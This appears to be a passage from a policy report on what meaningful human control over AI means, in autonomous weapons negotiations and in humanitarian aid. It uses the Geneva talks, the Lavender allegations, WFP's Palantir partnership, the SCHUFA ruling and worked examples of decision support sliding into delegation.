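| Wording | Where it appears | What it means for a weapon that lacks such control |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Article 36's proposals since 2013 | A treaty should prohibit it |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | US directive of 2012, revised in 2023 | It does not meet US design policy |
| Context-appropriate human control and judgement | Geneva draft of November 2024 | The draft bans its use |
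| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Geneva draft of December 2025 | No separate ban, but states may not use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law |
| Control and human judgment | Final weeks of the Geneva drafting, September 2026 | States disagree on whether the words add anything to existing law |

The September report kept the link between human control and compliance with the law, which Article 36 (2025) had called central to the whole text. States disagree about what that link requires. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria's delegate says that "humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems", almost exactly what Staehelin said about aid. Russia's delegate also calls human control important but wants each state to choose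 its forms and methods, which would let a government set a definition it could easily meet.

Turkey went further just before the experts adopted the report. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The claim about constant control is easy to accept, because the ICRC's limits do not require it either. If Turkey is right about the legal standard, the phrase adds nothing to armies' existing obligations.

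The experts made progress on which weapons the description covers. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation of vehicles, from a category such as "tanks", within which the machine chooses. A system that chooses within a category counts as an autonomous weapon, so the fact that a person typed in the category is not enough to show that a person was in control.

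### What states agreed in November 2026

The treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' work, and finished on the morning of Saturday 21 November. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty by the end of 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

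States agreed only to give the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not open treaty negotiations, and Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

States left open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and will decide only once the drafting ends, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold says the instrument's content is also unclear. The decision to draft it therefore does not settle what human control means, who must exercise it, or whether states may use weapons without it. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough.

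Majority support made little difference under the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch reported that by September the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 70 of the treaty's members in favour of negotiations, already a majority. During the conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", while Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Both descriptions are defensible, because the experts can still draft a treaty if every state wants one, but no state has committed itself to accepting it and any state can block it.

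American and Chinese leaders endorsed human control in much broader terms. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that same month, and China's account of the meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The word "involved" is also weak, because it would cover both an officer who studied a target for a day and one who clicked "approve" without reading the file.

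### When an officer formally decides

Most military AI does not fire weapons. Decision-support systems combine satellite images, phone signals, social media posts and other data to give an officer an analysis or a recommended target. Because the officer makes the decision, these systems usually fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

Governments considered narrowing that gap in July 2024, when the Geneva draft extended its description of autonomous weapons to include those that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 supported the addition because it would prevent bad-faith readings. The December 2025 draft contains no such sentence, so an army could argue that a weapon is not autonomous because someone presses a button each time, however little that person knows.

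The ICRC says the outputs of these systems "can inform but must not displace the need for legal determinations". If software gives a 92% likelihood that a man belongs to an armed group, the officer still has to establish whether he is a lawful target now, how many civilians are nearby, whether the harm to them would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and whether using a different weapon or attacking later would spare them. The score helps answer only part of the first question. An officer becomes what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp" by launching the attack based on the score alone.

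The ICRC does not ask armies to give up these tools. Some armies already use software to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and commanders treat the estimate as one source among several. Other programs could warn troops that civilians are present, recognise protective emblems or help choose a less destructive weapon. Faster analysis could give an officer more time to think, if the army does not use the time saved to attack more targets.

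War also creates problems for software, and better engineering may not remove them. Enemies try to deceive the software and change their habits once fighting starts, so its training data can soon be out of date. Several systems may feed into one another, so an early error passes through the whole chain. Officers under pressure are especially prone to automation bias.

The ICRC recommends that decision-support systems have displays that don't overwhelm users and that let them challenge a result. It also recommends testing how people are likely to use a system as well as how the software performs, and wants armies to repeat the tests whenever the system or its purpose changes. It would rule out using these systems in the command and control of nuclear weapons, or to supply targets directly to weapons that attack people autonomously. It also says that decisions to detain someone must remain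 with human authorities, who need direct contact with the detainees.

### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known allegation about such a system comes from *'Lavender'*, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, mostly of low rank, in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. They said the army approved the system's lists for sweeping use after officers checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found it right about 90% of the time.

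According to the sources, staff often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One officer said he added no value as a human apart from being a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives "eligible to attack". It said its directives require analysts to independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own additional rules.

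The dispute is about what officers did. The military describes what its directives require, while the sources describe how staff behaved under pressure, so both accounts could be partly true. They conflict outright on other points, since the sources say officers treated the output almost as an order. Anonymous officers may exaggerate or know only their own unit, and an army accused of unlawful killing has an interest in denying it. Logs showing what analysts opened, for how long, and how often they rejected a name would do much to settle the dispute, but the military has not published any.

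If the sources are right, one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review a list of 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample also held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is male would catch hardly any of those errors, because a man with no link to an armed group would also pass.

Twenty seconds could be enough for a last look at a file that analysts had spent two days compiling, so the short time alone does not prove that the review was a formality. The serious part of the allegation is that the short check replaced the investigation. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the procedure would then have failed to track whether the man was a fighter, which determined whether an attack was lawful. The tracing condition might still have been met, but by the commanders who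 approved the list knowing that roughly one name in ten was wrong, rather than by the officer at the screen.

### Does control deliver what its defenders want?

In *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'* (2024), the philosopher Linda Eggert questions the concept itself. She argues that appealing to human control does not secure the main purposes it is supposed to serve, which are compliance with the law, respect for human dignity and responsibility for what weapons do.

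The argument that human control improves compliance with the law is the easiest to challenge, because whether it reduces unlawful killings depends on the evidence. Soldiers get tired, frightened and vengeful, and a machine that followed the rules more reliably would save lives if people did not intervene. Human control also doesn't guarantee lawful use, since a person with complete control of a weapon can use it for a massacre.

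The ICRC answers that humanitarian law places its duties on people, so people must decide whether an attack is lawful. This describes current law accurately, but it does not show why states should keep the law that way. A stronger answer is that a commander who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects has no basis for judging whether the attack is lawful. Control over those effects is a way to comply with the law, and the limits on the area and duration of a weapon's use help provide that control. This argument would be weaker if tests showed that a weapon could reliably make such judgements by itself in real battles.

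Eggert's criticism is most persuasive on dignity. A man killed by a distant operator after a glance at a screen has not obviously received more respect than one selected by an algorithm, so the general argument that people should be treated as persons gives little support to a thin form of control. It better supports the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people, which does not depend on the idea of control because it would apply however well a commander understood the weapon.

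Responsibility is harder to assess. A commander may have had as much control as anyone could and still be blameless when a weapon does something nobody could have foreseen. Blaming her anyway would give the public a culprit, but it would be unfair. States could also compensate victims without finding any individual at fault, which would meet part of the demand for responsibility even without human control over each strike.

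The tracing condition offers the best reply because it applies before anyone uses the weapon. It forbids launching a weapon that nobody understands well enough to answer for, though it does not guarantee that a guilty person can be found after every accident. Under this condition, the commander in the valley would have had to keep her drone on the ground until someone explained the update. Very complex weapons might never meet the condition, and the result would then be something close to the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons.

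This reply defends a particular kind of control, which creates a problem for campaigners. If control requires only tracking and tracing, a weapon could meet both conditions while nobody watches it, and in principle even when its target is a person. The ICRC would still prohibit that weapon, but it would have to justify the prohibition on grounds other than control.

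## How much of the military idea applies to aid?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, tracking and tracing, are general enough for an aid agency to use. But an agency that copied military safeguards unchanged would guard against the wrong mistakes, because aid work and military work differ in what can go wrong and who has to prevent it.

| | War | Aid |
|---|---|---|
| What people mainly fear | Force hits someone it should have spared | A family in need is left off a list |
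| Whom the rules address | Commanders and fighters, under binding law | Organisations, mostly under their own policies |
| Whether anyone can repair an error | Rarely | Sometimes, if someone notices in time |
| How many cases one choice settles | Often a single attack | Often thousands of households |
| What sets the pace | The enemy | Distribution dates, staff numbers and hunger |
| What to do when in doubt | Hold fire | Keep feeding the family, at the expense of others if food is short |

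The legal basis for human control in war has no close equivalent in aid. Combatants cannot transfer their legal judgements to software, as the ICRC argued in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), but no comparable rule requires a caseworker to judge each family's need in person.

Switching off a payment system can also harm the people who depend on it, because they stop being paid, whereas switching off a weapon stops it from killing. An off switch in aid is therefore safe only if there is something to fall back on, such as last month's list of recipients.

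Mistakes in aid seem less serious than they are because they can be repaired. Everyone on the street can see a wrongly bombed house, but a family's removal from an aid list may go unnoticed, particularly if the family can't afford the journey to complain.

### Removing a household from a food register

The World Food Programme (WFP) already uses AI to check its registers. In 2025 it piloted a Registration Anomalies Detection tool with partners including CERN, the European physics laboratory, and it planned to use the tool more widely in 2026. The following invented example goes further, from finding odd records to removing people from a register.

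An agency feeds 9,000 households in a district full of displaced people. To take families that have moved away off the list, its software removes any household that misses two monthly distributions in a row. One household it removes is that of a mother with three children. She missed March because fighting closed the road to the distribution point, and April because she was at the hospital with her youngest son. She still lives in the district and has run out of flour.

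Tracking requires the software to respond to the reasons that matter. The agency wants to remove families that have left, because they no longer need food there and others do. The software would have removed the mother if she had moved to another city, but it also removed her when she stayed. Its output was the same whether or not the agency's reason applied, so it failed the tracking condition.

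In a better arrangement, the decision would depend on whether the household has left or registered twice, whether it still meets the programme's criteria, and why it was absent. It would not depend on the family's ethnic group, which side of the front line it lives on, or a manager's wish to show a donor that fraud is falling. Aid has an advantage over war here, because the principle of impartiality already establishes that decisions should be based on need.

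As with the drone, staff could correct the problem without changing the software. They could ignore absences in any month when the road was closed, or visit each household before removing it. Neither fix would help much if funding fell by a third and the agency had to remove 3,000 households. Nobody's need would have changed, so the software would have to respond to differences in need between families, and facts about the mother alone couldn't show whether removing her was right.

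Tracing requires someone who understands the system and can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The developer knows that the software treats every absence alike, and the field officer knows about the road, but the manager in the capital, who approved the automatic removals, knows neither. When the mother asks who took her off the list, she is probably asking someone from a local charity that hands out the food and had no say in the decision.

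The head of the food programme would be the best person to answer her, but only after learning how the software treats absences, finding out what happened on the road, and accepting responsibility for using the software that month. Without such a person, staff can easily shift responsibility onto the computer, a risk the ICRC calls a "moral buffer".

A drone has to track its commander's reasons only until it strikes. A removal takes effect again at every distribution, so the agency needs a good reason for it each time. A careful check on the day of removal wouldn't be enough, because even if the mother really had left in April, she might be back by June.

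### Limits on what the software may do

Most of the limits that the ICRC proposes for autonomous weapons have a useful counterpart in aid. For the food register, they might look like this:

| Limit on a weapon | Counterpart in aid | Possible rule for the food register |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Types of case | The software may look for duplicate records, but may not judge who is poor enough |
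| Duration | Period | A recommendation expires after 30 days unless staff renew it with fresh data |
| Area | Population | The software may run only in camps where staff have measured its errors |
| Number of strikes | Number of removals | No more than 50 households a week |
| Supervision and deactivation | Permitted actions | The software may flag a household but not suspend it, and staff can return to last month's list |

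The limit on types of case matters most, because it keeps the software to questions that have a factual answer. The population limit guards against the common mistake of assuming that a model that works in a settled camp will work as well for families who arrived last week, whose records are thin and whose circumstances are changing quickly.

A weekly cap on removals limits the harm from mistakes but lets real duplicates draw rations for longer. Suppose staff let the software remove duplicates by itself, and it finds 400, of which one in ten is wrong. If it removes them all at once, 40 families lose their food before anyone can complain. If it removes 50 a week, about five families lose their food in the first week, and their complaints give staff a chance to stop the rest. But the 360 real duplicates draw a second ration for an average of three and a half weeks longer, which uses about 1,260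 weekly rations. An agency with full warehouses should accept that loss. One that is already turning families away has a harder choice, and might do better to check the 400 records by hand.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people does not carry over to aid. The purpose of targeting in aid is to choose between people, so a literal equivalent would prohibit every ranked list. The closest equivalent is a much narrower ban on removing anyone from an aid list without a human decision.

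### One vocabulary for two subjects

The ICRC treats military AI separately from its own use of AI and leaves armies out of its AI policy, probably because it has a different role in each. It can choose its own software and set rules for its staff, but it can only press armies to obey the law and press states to strengthen it. If one document covered both subjects, an army might treat binding law as aspirational guidance, or defend its targeting software by citing the ICRC's own use of AI.

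Yet the two fields largely share a vocabulary. In a 2019 paper, the ICRC called for a "human-centred approach" to AI in armed conflict. Its 2024 policy uses the same phrase for the ICRC's own work and repeats the paper's definition of machine learning. Speaking about autonomous weapons in Wuzhen, Staehelin said that humans must remain in control however sophisticated the technology, as he had said about aid.

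In 2019 the ICRC set a weaker standard for humanitarian action than for armed conflict. It called human "control and judgement" essential in armed conflict, but for humanitarian action it referred only to "human involvement" in decisions with significant consequences. By 2025 Staehelin was demanding control in aid as well, so the standard for aid had become stricter, at least in speeches.

The military debate has also borrowed civilian ideas. The 2019 paper cites civilian examples to support human control in war. Google had suggested that society may sometimes want a person to make the final decision "no matter how accurate an AI system" is, and Microsoft had called for "meaningful human review" of sensitive uses of facial recognition. An aid agency that asks for human control can therefore draw on civilian precedents as well as the debate on weapons.

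### Shared suppliers and wanted data

An aid organisation that treats military and humanitarian AI separately in its policies may still buy software from a company that also sells to armies. The ICRC has committed not to use AI suppliers that take a direct part in activities contributing to armed conflict or are closely linked to the warring parties' military activities. It also looks for open-source alternatives to avoid depending on politicised products. In *Trying to square the circle*, Devidal (2024) explains that the choice of provider can affect how communities and warring parties see the ICRC, and calls for better checks on suppliers.

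The rule may be hard to follow, because an organisation that reads "closely linked" more strictly can buy fewer mainstream products. Access Now finds that technology companies are replacing their human rights commitments with "defence-oriented pitches". Its case study on OpenAI describes the company's path from non-profit to defence contractor. Many aid workers use OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Aid data can also be useful to an army. In 2019 the ICRC warned of an increasing "personalization of warfare", in which software combines personal information from many sources to determine whether someone can be attacked. A food register may hold names, phone numbers, family ties and locations. Aid agencies collect these details to find hungry people, but they would also help someone trying to find a particular person.

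Outsiders can get such data without the agency's consent. On 14 May 2026 someone broke into the application that people in Gaza use to register for WFP assistance. The intrusion exposed the data of 600,000 households, according to The African Mirror's *Data of 600000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack*. WFP shut the platform down and said the breach had not affected SCOPE, its main register of recipients. It has not publicly identified the intruder, and The Record reported that it was unclear whether any information had leaked. Nobody has shown that a party to the conflict obtained the data. But a caseworker's careful review of each file would not have prevented the breach.

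### The World Food Programme and Palantir

The longest-running dispute over a shared supplier concerns Palantir, a US data-analytics company that received early funding from the CIA's venture capital arm. WFP began a pilot with Palantir in 2017 and announced a larger partnership in 2019, reportedly worth about $45 million and free of charge to WFP. WFP built a system called DOTS on Palantir's Foundry software, and most of its logistics and supply-chain operations now use DOTS.

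WFP argued that even small improvements in efficiency could save a great deal, because it was feeding some 90 million people in about 80 countries and buying 3 million tonnes of food a year. According to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*, WFP said the pilot had already saved $30 million and that Palantir would not see data that could be linked to individuals. WFP also said it would keep full control of its data.

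Critics doubted both assurances. In Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019), the signatories, including Patrick Vinck, warned that combining large datasets can sometimes identify people even after an agency has removed their names. Because the partnership aimed partly to flag "potential misuse", they also feared biased models and asked for a way for people to challenge the conclusions drawn about them. They expected leaving Palantir to become expensive. Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal* also objects on grounds of neutrality, because Palantir is close to a state that is a party to many of the conflicts where WFP works. In *The WFP and Palantir controversy should be a wake-up call*, Raymond, Walker McDonald and Chandran (2019) treated the dispute as a problem for the whole humanitarian community.

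Seven years later the argument is much the same, but there is more evidence. A second open letter, Global Digital Justice Forum's *DROP PALANTIR* (2026), quotes a leaked audit from August 2025 in which WFP's inspector general found that the agency had not adequately addressed key privacy concerns about DOTS and had no "clearly defined exit strategy". A published WFP audit from 2024 had already found that WFP lacked a comprehensive framework for managing the risks of outside suppliers. According to the letter, WFP nevertheless renewed the partnership for five years in July 2026, but Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, described the renewal as still in preparation on 10 August.

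The signatories want WFP to stop working with Palantir and commission an independent public review. They point out that the company works for the US military and immigration authorities and formed a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024. They argue that data on food routes, obstacles and distribution points could help someone restrict civilians' access to food, but acknowledge that there is no proof this has happened.

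WFP's Jean-Martin Bauer has said that "there's no beneficiary information transiting through that software". The signatories reply that WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the main applications used with SCOPE, for "data reconciliation". Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the recipients' data in the system as aggregate. All three statements could be true if DOTS compares totals, such as rations sent and rations collected, without processing any names. WFP could settle the question by publishing the contract and a map of its data flows.

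The critics' strongest argument is that WFP depends on Palantir. If WFP cannot easily leave, it has limited power to refuse new terms or a change in the software. Their weakest argument is about leaked names, for which they have no direct evidence. Neutrality is a serious concern even if no data ever leaks, because an armed group may stop WFP's convoys if it believes they supply data to an enemy. The ICRC's rule on suppliers would probably exclude Palantir, but it does not bind WFP.

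### Is "meaningful human control" the right term?

The term "control" suits a machine that acts by itself and might do something its user did not intend, but much of the software in aid only ranks, matches or summarises. The mother in the example wants to know who decided that she no longer needed food, on what grounds, and whether that person will reconsider.

"Accountable human decision" more exactly describes what she is owed. It means that a person decided her case and that someone must answer to her for the result. It also covers omissions, because leaving a family off a list is a decision too. The term makes it harder to defend an empty procedure, such as a manager approving 500 removals with one click, because the manager has not really decided each case.

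The term also leaves two problems unaddressed. WFP's staff could make an accountable decision in every case and still depend on a supplier they cannot leave. An organisation could also name a caseworker as accountable without giving them the time or authority to disagree. Meaningful human control addresses both problems because it depends on whether people have the means to shape the outcome.

Aid organisations need both meaningful human control and accountable human decisions, but they should promise families the latter. An agency that promised a mother only meaningful human control could keep its word by supervising the software well, even if nobody ever opened her file.

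## When does assistance become delegation?

With most AI tools in aid, a person still signs off on the decision, so the tools' makers can truthfully call them decision support. But if the tool's output settles the outcome in practice, the judgement has been delegated to the machine, whoever signs. Vinck and Pham warn that in organisations under pressure, assistance "can quickly become delegation". They add that a recommendation can gain undue authority when it appears on a dashboard or matches what a donor expects. Delegation tends to follow from small decisions about how a tool presents its results, and managers seldom choose it outright.

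### Six routes to delegation

The simplest way for assistance to become delegation is through a ranked list with a cut-off. Suppose a charity has 500 shelter kits, and software ranks 2,000 families by the damage to their homes that it detects in aerial photographs. The manager approves the first 500. The families in places 500 and 501 have damage scores of 0.612 and 0.611, a difference much smaller than the software's usual error, but only the first of them gets a kit. The manager set the number of families but had no part in choosing which ones.

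Software can also determine which cases a person judges. A hotline in a refugee camp might receive 900 messages a week and use a language model to pass the 60 it rates most urgent to its only protection officer. A woman writes that there is "trouble at the water point" because she doesn't dare to name the man who assaulted her there, and the model leaves her message among the other 840. The officer may handle all 60 cases well and never learn of hers. *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) describes a similar filter at Facebook, where, according to anecdotal reports, dozens of users had to complain about a post before a moderator saw it.

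Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" obscures what the person actually does. A system can wait for a person's answer and still make one answer much easier to give, for example by setting a default that stands unless someone changes it. An intake form might arrive with "no referral" already filled in. A caseworker can accept this with one click, but to refer someone to a protection specialist she must write a justification and wait for her supervisor. If she has 40 forms to finish by evening, she will probably accept the default in most of the doubtful cases.

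Summaries influence decisions by changing what people believe about the situation. Data Friendly Space runs GANNET SituationHub, which drafts overviews of crises from a collection of documents. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, is the organisation's own account of the system's errors. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system took in government propaganda as crisis information. It also cited a UNICEF document while drawing the content from a similar report on Cameroon. In an overview of the Palestinian territories, it merged information about Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were. People caught these errors, but a donor who divided money using the merged overview would have relied on an average that described neither Gaza nor the West Bank.

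Translation can have the same effect on a single case. One non-profit told Edwards and colleagues that AI translation can remove cultural nuance and emotional meaning. If a woman uses an idiom that her neighbours would understand as a death threat, and the AI translates it as "he was angry with me", the caseworker will assess the wrong risk.

The weights in a score are harder to notice. Suppose a vulnerability score gives three points for a disability, two for living alone and one for each child. A disabled man who lives alone gets five points and a mother of four gets four, so he comes first. If a consultant then raises the value of each child to one and a half points, she gets six and comes first, even though neither person's circumstances have changed and no caseworker has reviewed their files. With machine learning, as in Togo, nobody picks the weights. They are the ones that best predicted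 consumption in a survey, and they may not match anyone's view of whose need is most urgent.

An AI agent can carry out a whole series of such steps. Say a finance officer asks one to clean the register and prepare Friday's cash payments. It finds two records with the same surname, phone number and birth date, merges them, recalculates the household's size, updates its score and writes a payment file of 6,000 lines, which she approves. The records belong to two sisters-in-law who share a phone and whose papers both give 1 January because nobody knew their real birthdays. One family gets no money because of a merger three steps before the file the officer saw. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and treats access to data and the right to act on it as separate permissions.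 In this example, the officer's single request covered all four functions and both permissions.

Delegating work to an AI agent does not transfer legal responsibility for it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned companies of this in October 2026 (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). Its director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The ICO also called for evidence on such agents by 20 November.

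### Ten thousand households

To illustrate the effect of hiding cases, suppose a district has 10,000 households, 2,900 of them are eligible for aid, and the agency can pay 2,900. A model selects 2,900 households, of which 47% are eligible, the same precision as Togo's phone model.

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1,363 | 1,537 | 2,900 |
| Not selected | 1,537 | 5,563 | 7,100 |
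| Total | 2,900 | 7,100 | 10,000 |

The agency wants a human check, so a reviewer examines every household on the selected list. Suppose she makes no mistakes and removes all 1,537 households that do not qualify. A donor who audits the remaining recipients will find no errors. But 1,537 eligible households, 53% of the total, still receive nothing because she never saw their files.

Her work has also freed 1,537 places, which the agency could give to the next households in the ranking. About 22% of the unselected households are eligible, so if the lower part of the ranking is no better than chance, roughly 333 of the newcomers will qualify. The programme would then reach 1,696 of the eligible households, or 58%. It would reach more if that part of the ranking were better than chance. To find every missed family, the reviewer might have to read almost all of the other 7,100 files. At ten minutes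 each, that would add about 1,183 hours to the 483 she has already spent.

The reviewer had the information, time, competence and authority to decide the 2,900 cases she saw, but the model's ranking determined the outcome of the other 7,100.

### When a score counts as the decision

In its SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a company that said it only supplied scores. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

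SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automatic, so the argument over Article 22 of the GDPR was mainly about whether a score is a decision. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Calculating a score that plays such a "determining role" is itself a decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

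The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not get a full explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

An aid organisation could easily create the same gap. If a company scores households for a charity in the EU, and the charity refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, the company is in much the same position as SCHUFA. In the district above, the score determines the outcome for the 7,100 households below the cut-off, because the agency refuses all of them. For the 2,900 above it, the score served as advice, and the reviewer overturned the result more than half the time.

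The ruling leaves a good deal open. The Court took its description of the banks' behaviour from the German court, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. It gave no percentage, so nobody knows whether following a score in 80% of cases would be enough. The Court also stressed that three parties were involved. An agency that calculates its own scores cannot claim that someone else holds the explanation, and its case would depend on whether its staff took a real part in the decision. The ride-hailing company Uber faced that question, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links its €825 million fine to automated decisions under Article 22. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, draws the lesson that a company which builds its own system still owes people meaningful human involvement.

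### Quasi-automation

Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that would be fully automatic except that a person rubber-stamps their outputs. One of his examples is border control, where software uses booking records and social media to pick out passengers for a search. Officers can in theory ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks they almost never do, partly because the police also use the searches to test whether the software works. He bases this on conversations with people who know the system rather than on counts of what officers did, so it is more a plausible suspicion than a finding. He also cites an estimate that EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller.

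Organisations have a legal reason to include a person in an automated decision. Rules on automated decisions often stop applying once a human takes part, and that human then takes the blame. At the border, an officer is personally liable for a wrongful search, while no framework makes the software's developers liable. Wagner wants the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation too.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising it. Several concern whether operators have enough time, training, support and information, and real authority to disagree. Another is whether they have to adapt to the system instead of the system serving them. The most useful criterion for an aid agency may be liability. Wagner argues that the more blame an operator would bear for a failure, the more likely it is that the employer put them there to absorb it. A village volunteer who has to sign a computer-generated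 food list fits this description well.

### What regulators now expect

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports a similar problem in recruitment. Most employers believed their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that it was making them. One case study describes a manager who can see every candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads the green files, looks at some amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It also cites a survey of 1,000 recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

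Under the UK's amended law, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The ICO's March draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains that a trained person with the authority to change the result must consider the relevant data for each individual before the decision takes effect. Designing the system does not count, because it happens long before anyone applies. Spot checks do not count either. In the 10,000-household district, a random check of 200 refused files would find about 43 eligible households, which would be a valuable warning but would leave nearly 1,500 others without aid.

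The guidance is not final. In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The Dutch data protection authority seems to ask for more than the British draft does. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority's July 2025 guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The British draft mentions the data and factors on which the decision was based. Read literally, a reviewer could satisfy the British requirement by checking the same phone records the model used, while the Dutch guidance would also require the reviewer to consider, for example, that the family's only earner died last week.

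The American privacy group EPIC objects that the ICO's rules are too narrow and leave a loophole for people who act solely on a machine's conclusion. The ICO's view of the red candidates partly answers this, since a thoughtless click does not count as involvement. But someone has to show that the click was thoughtless, and the organisation holds the records. The ICO says employers can either involve a person properly in every case or accept that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards that the law then requires.

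### A test for delegation

The legal test is whether a decision was automated. An aid manager needs to know earlier whether staff are still making the decisions, including when they use tools that the law may not cover. Five questions can help the manager judge this.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the person see the evidence? | The screen shows a score, or only the cases that the software ranked highly |
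| Do they have time to weigh it? | The daily quota leaves a minute for each file |
| Do they know the system's weaknesses? | Nobody has told them that the model cannot score people without phones |
| Can they differ without penalty? | Disagreeing requires a written reason and agreeing does not |
| Do they sometimes differ? | The log shows 2,900 approvals and no changes |

Evidence comes first because the other four conditions are of little use without it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) concludes that people who have no information beyond what an advanced system gives them are far from having meaningful control. Time, training and authority appear in both Wagner's criteria and the ICO's.

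The words "without penalty" matter because formal authority to overrule the software can be worthless if staff are penalised for using it. A caseworker has to explain herself if she wrongly overrules the software, but can blame the software if she wrongly follows it. Mahanta and Johnson warn that organisations which discourage disagreement with algorithms will get less accurate oversight from their staff.

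The last question, also from Wagner, tests reviewers' behaviour rather than the procedure. The right rate of disagreement depends on how often the system is wrong. If a tool for finding duplicate records is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer might change one result in a hundred. In the 10,000-household district, a reviewer who changed one selection in a hundred would correct 29 errors at most and leave more than 1,500 on the list. A manager therefore needs an independent estimate of the error rate to learn much from the log.

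### A summary in an asylum case

In a hypothetical case, a woman seeks asylum because her husband's family has threatened to kill her. Her claim depends partly on whether the police at home would protect her. The official handling it searches ecoi.net, the Austrian Red Cross database, and finds a 60-page report. An AI-drafted summary mentions that the police have set up special units for violence against women, but omits the detail on page 41 that these units exist only in the capital, 600 kilometres from her village. Staff who checked the summary only for invented details would miss this omission.

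The official has access to the full report, but she will see the evidence only if she opens it and reads as far as page 41. She is unlikely to have time. If her search returns a dozen reports of this length, reading them all at two minutes a page would take 24 hours. She may also not know that software drafted the summary, or that a summary can omit the exception that matters. The strongest point in favour of this arrangement is that she can disagree with the summary. She does not have to give it any weight, and the woman's lawyer can show her page 41.

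The fifth question needs adjusting for summaries, because a summary makes no recommendation to reject. The nearest equivalent is to ask how often officials open the full report and how often their decisions cite something the summary left out. If both are rare, officials are in effect using the summaries as their only evidence.

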